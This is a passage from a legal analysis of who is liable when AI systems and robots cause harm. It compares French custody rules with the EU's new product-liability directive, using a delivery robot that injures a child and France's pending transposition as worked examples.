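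This approach keeps Goldman's idea that liability should follow control, but it assesses control once, when the system is classified, instead of after each accident. A victim hurt by a second-degree system would not need to know whether the cause was internal. That is a considerable advantage, because finding the cause was the hardest part of divided custody and is even harder with an opaque system.

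The old question returns through the exception for design defects. Under Vial's draft, a system has such a defect if its action was abnormal in view of its purpose, its technical characteristics, its learning and the context in which it was deployed. A deployer would have good reason to argue that the action was abnormal, because proof of a defect would remove its share of the damages. The reference to learning is also awkward, because a system that the deployer has trained badly might count as acting normally when it does what that training would lead one to expect.

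In a supply chain, the draft treats whoever made the most substantial intellectual, moral and financial contribution as the developer. This gives the victim one defendant, but that defendant could be a general model's supplier who did not know anyone would put the model in a robot.

### A delivery robot injures a passer-by

Suppose a firm buys a delivery robot and runs it on pavements, the developer updates its software remotely, and the robot knocks down a child. The results below are inferred from the custody rules, not taken from court decisions. They leave aside the rules on defective products and the 1985 law on road accidents, either of which might displace the general rule on liability for things.

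The robot was moving and struck the child, so a court would presume that it played an active part. Under single custody, the firm is presumed to be the custodian because it owns the robot, and it would very probably be liable whatever caused the accident, whereas under divided custody its liability would depend on the cause.

If the firm sent the robot along a route that the developer's instructions prohibited, the firm would be liable under divided custody too, because choosing the route is a matter of use. The firm might reply that a well-designed robot would have refused the route. That argument could help it recover part of the damages from the developer, but it should not defeat the child's claim, since the firm's own decision put the robot there.

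The two approaches give different results if the robot was on a permitted route and its vision model mistook the child for a shadow. With a single custodian, the firm pays and then tries to recover from the developer. If custody is divided, the developer is liable as custodian of the structure, and the firm avoids liability if it can show that the error was internal. The developer could also argue that the error was within the normal limits of the technology, since even a good vision model sometimes makes mistakes. A court that required a hidden defect before dividing custody might then find none and leave liability with the firm.

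Suppose the firm had retrained the vision model on its own recordings. If the law recognised only one custodian, the firm would again be liable. Under divided custody, the firm should still be liable if the retraining caused the error, because it had remade that part of the structure, but the developer should be liable if the original model would have made the same mistake. To find out whether it would have, an expert would have to run both versions on the robot's recording of the accident, which would be possible only if someone had kept the recording and the original model.

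If nobody can establish the cause, single custody helps the child most, because the firm is liable whatever the cause. Under divided custody, the result depends on which presumption the court adopts. A presumption based on ownership would make the firm liable, while one based on the robot's own dynamism would make the developer liable. Guegan suggests fitting robots with black boxes like those in aircraft, one recording commands and sensor failures and another recording sound and images. These records would leave fewer causes unknown, but if the developer stored them on its own servers, it would control evidence that could be used against it.

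Leasing the robot to the firm instead of selling it could reverse several of these results, because the developer, as owner, would be the presumed custodian. Under the formula from the 1960 oxygen decision, the developer would have to show that the firm had received every possibility of preventing the harm, which would be difficult while the developer alone could change the software. A court that insisted on a single custodian might then hold the developer liable even for the prohibited route, whereas under divided custody the firm would still be liable for that accident.

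## New product-liability rules and what they leave to custody, 2022 to December 2026

On 28 September 2022 the European Commission proposed two directives that would affect who pays for harm done by AI. The first, *Proposition de directive du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (Commission européenne, 2022), would replace the 1985 rules on defective products, which the delivery-robot example left aside. The second, COM(2022) 496, dealt with fault-based claims and would not have made anyone strictly liable. It would have let courts order developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence, and in some cases presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did.

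The European Parliament and the Council adopted the product proposal on 23 October 2024 as *Directive (UE) 2024/2853 du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2024). According to Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues (2026), in *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*, the Commission announced in February 2025 that it intended to withdraw the fault proposal and formally did so on 6 October 2025. In its 2025 work programme, the Commission said it was withdrawing the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and that it would consider whether to table another proposal or take a different approach.

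The surviving directive concerns those who make, modify or supply products, while the withdrawn one would also have helped victims sue a firm that only runs an AI system. A French victim who wants to sue such a firm still depends on French law, mainly the rules on liability for fault or custody.

### What the directive asks of developers

The directive treats software as a product, whether standalone or built into a machine. *Délais de transposition de la directive européenne 2024/2853*, a written question by Houlié, a member of the National Assembly, lists AI systems among the products now covered. Claims against a developer therefore no longer raise the old argument about whether software is a "thing". A patient injured by a diagnostic program's wrong result could sue the program's maker without pointing to a tangible object. But the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied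 outside a commercial activity, so a developer who gives a model away may not be liable for it, though a company that builds the same model into a robot it sells would be.

The rule on "manufacturer's control" is the closest to Goldman's theory. Kowalski (2026) sets out the definition in *Rapport sur le projet de transposition en droit français de la directive*, written for the council of the Paris Bar. A manufacturer has control if it carries out, authorises or allows the addition of a component or a change to the product. It also has control if it can supply software updates, itself or through someone else, so a developer that could send an update but never does is still in control.

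Control matters mainly because it limits the manufacturer's defences. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software or updates within its control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. Kowalski gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that crashes after a faulty remote update. Control also narrows the defence that the Camembert dairy used successfully, which was based on what science could detect at the time. The relevant knowledge now includes what became known while the manufacturer still had control.

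Houlié notes that courts must also consider a product's capacity to learn or change when they decide whether it is defective. A developer therefore could not disclaim responsibility for dangerous behaviour its robot learned in use just because the robot did not behave that way when it left the factory.

A person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, is liable as a manufacturer. Roughly, a modification is substantial if it passes the threshold in the relevant safety rules or, where those rules set none, if it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment and makes the product more dangerous. The modifier can escape liability for a defect in a part that the modification did not affect.

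### Evidence, presumptions and damage

The victim still bears the burden of proof, as under the 1985 rules, but the directive lightens it, partly through disclosure. If the victim has made a plausible claim, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as long as the disclosure is necessary and proportionate and the judge protects trade secrets. Defendants can ask for disclosure too.

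The directive also creates presumptions that the defendant can rebut. As Kowalski explains, a court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances. If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes causation. In very complex cases, if the victim faces excessive difficulty even after disclosure but shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court can presume either or both. This last rule seems well suited to opaque AI systems, although the victim may still need an expert to show that likelihood.

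The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised harm to psychological health. It also covers damage to property, now without the 500-euro threshold that was the subject of a case France lost, and the loss or corruption of data that the victim does not use professionally. It does not cover the defective product itself or property used only for professional purposes. Houlié adds that pure economic loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination remain outside it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but that the directive does not compensate the customer for money the agent loses. ActuIA contrasts this with JPMorgan, which leaves such losses with its client. The directive also gives no new claim to a person whom an automated system wrongly refuses credit.

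### Manufacturer's control and custody of structure

Kowalski does not mention custody. The comparison below is an inference from the two sets of rules.

| | Manufacturer's control | Custody of structure |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers liability | A defect, including one that appears after sale while the manufacturer keeps control | Harm caused by the thing's internal make-up |
| Whether the victim must show a defect | Yes, with the help of presumptions | Not in principle, but courts usually looked for a hidden manufacturing defect |
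| How long it lasts | Ten years from marketing, restarted by a substantial modification, or 25 years for injuries slow to appear | No date set by the theory |
| Who can be sued | The manufacturer, component makers, importers, some intermediaries and substantial modifiers | Whoever has custody of the structure, usually the maker |
| Who can sue | Individuals | Anyone the thing harms |

Custody of structure and control under the directive both make the maker answer for things that the holder cannot inspect or change. But custody was itself the ground for liability, whereas control extends the period for which a manufacturer must answer for defects.

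In one respect, manufacturer's control is closer to ordinary custody than Goldman's version was, because it rests on a power the developer still holds, as custody did in *Franck*, rather than one a bottler exercised years earlier. It also comes close to the 1960 oxygen decision, since a developer that can still send updates has kept one possible way to prevent the harm.

The time limits fit this reasoning less well. Only a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period. A developer could send a robot minor updates every month for twelve years and still be free of new claims after the tenth year, even though it had never lost control of the software. Under Goldman's theory, that control would have kept the developer liable.

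The new rules make supply chains easier for victims to deal with than divided custody does, because a victim can sue the company that assembled the robot, the maker of a defective software component, or both. Kowalski explains that the component's maker is liable alongside the maker of the finished product if the component was added under the latter's control. This rule should also cover the supplier of a general model, provided that its model was defective and made the robot defective.

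### France and the deadline of 9 December 2026

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose the directive into national law. A year before that date, Houlié asked the justice minister when Parliament would receive a bill, and whether the government meant to include it in the wider reform of civil liability begun in 2017. On 27 January 2026, the ministry department responsible for civil law sent a draft to the Paris Bar. The draft amended only articles 1245 to 1245-17 of the Civil Code, which contain the product rules, and left custody under article 1242 unchanged. This suggests that the directive will be transposed separately from the wider reform.

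Kowalski thought the draft generally sound but noted that it did not expressly cover medically recognised psychological harm, the loss of private data or the liability of software component makers. The government saw no need to add the directive's new criteria on interconnected products and cybersecurity to the Code, because it considered the existing definition of a defect broad enough. Kowalski accepted this, since French courts have not read that definition narrowly.

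In late October ActuIA still described the directive as awaiting transposition. The Élysée's *Compte rendu du Conseil des ministres du 25 novembre 2026* (2026) records that the economy minister presented a bill adapting French law to EU law on economic, financial, energy, consumer, health and employment matters. actuEL DJ's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l’avenir incertain*, published on 3 December, counts 52 articles, on subjects including foreign investment, the EU's AI regulation and environmental crime. Defective products appear neither in the bill's title nor among the subjects actuEL DJ highlights. Even if the bill does contain the transposition, it would be surprising if Parliament passed it within a fortnight. Vie publique's *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d’adaptation au droit de l’Union européenne* lists only the documents that accompany the government's text,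 and actuEL DJ reports that the previous bill of this kind has still not passed.

France therefore looks likely to miss the deadline, as it did by about ten years with the 1985 directive. A directive binds the state and does not by itself impose duties on a private developer, but French courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. Kowalski expects them to follow the directive's wording in case of doubt. That should work for software, because the Code already defines a product as any movable. It will not work everywhere, since a judge can hardly read a 25-year limit into an article that sets ten years.

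The new rules will not cover many machines. According to Parlement européen's *Responsabilité du fait des produits défectueux* (2024), they apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A robot that went into service in 2025 will normally stay under the old rules even if it injures someone in 2030, although a substantial modification after that date might bring it under the new ones.

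### The delivery robot under the new rules

Suppose France has transposed the directive, and the directive covers the robot that knocked down the child. If the firm had sent the robot along a prohibited route, the firm would still be liable as custodian. The developer might also be liable if people could reasonably expect the robot to refuse such a route, because a product must be safe for foreseeable uses, even prohibited ones. The firm's part in the accident would not reduce what the developer owed the child.

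If the robot was on a permitted route and its vision model misclassified the child as a shadow, the developer could still argue that even good models make mistakes. But a court might consider driving into a child in plain view on an ordinary pavement an obvious malfunction. If the developer kept the recordings on its own servers and refused to produce them when ordered, the court would presume a defect. The firm, as sole custodian, would be liable whether or not the robot was defective. The child could sue both, and would not have to wait for an expert to separate internal causes from external ones before being compensated.

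Under the custody analysis, the firm should be responsible for an error caused by its retraining of the vision model. Under the directive, much depends on whether the developer allowed the retraining. If the developer supplied a tool for that purpose, the change was arguably within its control, and it could remain liable for a defect that the firm's data introduced. If the firm retrained the model without permission and made it substantially more dangerous, the firm would probably become a manufacturer itself. An expert might still have to compare the two versions of the model to determine whether the retraining caused the error.

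When nobody can establish the cause, custody still helps the child most, because she can claim against the firm without any basis for saying that the robot was probably defective or had obviously malfunctioned. The presumptions may also be enough to hold the developer liable, but only if she has some such basis.

### What custody could still govern

The new rules most clearly leave room for custody in claims against deployers, because the directive does not affect national liability that rests on something other than a defect, and a deployer's liability as custodian does not require a defect. LeMagIT's *Devant le juge, qui est responsable des erreurs de l’IA ?* describes national courts as gradually working out a liability shared between designers and users of AI. This does not amount to divided custody, since a court can hold a developer liable for a defect and a deployer liable for fault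 without deciding who had custody.

Custody also covers harm done by a machine that is not defective. If a robot that meets every safety expectation knocks someone over, the victim has no product-liability claim but can sue the robot's custodian. That could well be the developer if it leases the robot out and keeps the software to itself. *González Sánchez* should not prevent such a claim, because the claim would rest on the developer's power over the robot and not on a defect. A claim based on custody of the structure, alleging that the robot was badly made, would meet the same objection as before.

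Custody may have slightly more scope where the directive does not compensate the damage. The directive protects individuals, so a company whose warehouse is wrecked by a supplier's robot needs another legal basis for its claim. In the 2018 case about a farm building, the Cour de cassation applied the product rules because France had extended them to professional property. If the transposing law drops that extension, the reason for the decision disappears, and the owner of such a building could try to sue the maker of a faulty robot as custodian of the robot's structure. The EU Court of Justice held in 2009 that the 1985 directive left damage to professional property to the states, and the same reasoning could answer the maker's objection that the new directive forbids stricter national rules. If courts remain reluctant to recognise custody of software, this claim would help only with tangible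 things, and a company whose AI agent loses its money would probably gain nothing.

The directive gives injured passers-by less reason to want custody divided, because they can now claim more easily against the developer under the product rules. Dividing custody of the robot would mostly help the firm, which could plead an internal error and leave the child to prove a defect against the developer. It may still seem unfair that a small delivery business must pay first for a mistake in software it cannot inspect.

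*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (July 2025), a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, also favours a single defendant. It proposes making one operator strictly liable to the victim for harm caused by a high-risk AI system, citing legal certainty, efficiency and uniform rules across the EU. When several parties might be liable, each has a reason to blame the others, and the victim suffers from the dispute. With one operator liable, the parties can divide the cost among themselves by contract or through later claims. This resembles the older French rule of one custodian for each thing, except that French law starts by presuming that the owner is the custodian. The developer might be the best choice of operator for an AI system that it runs remotely and changes every week.
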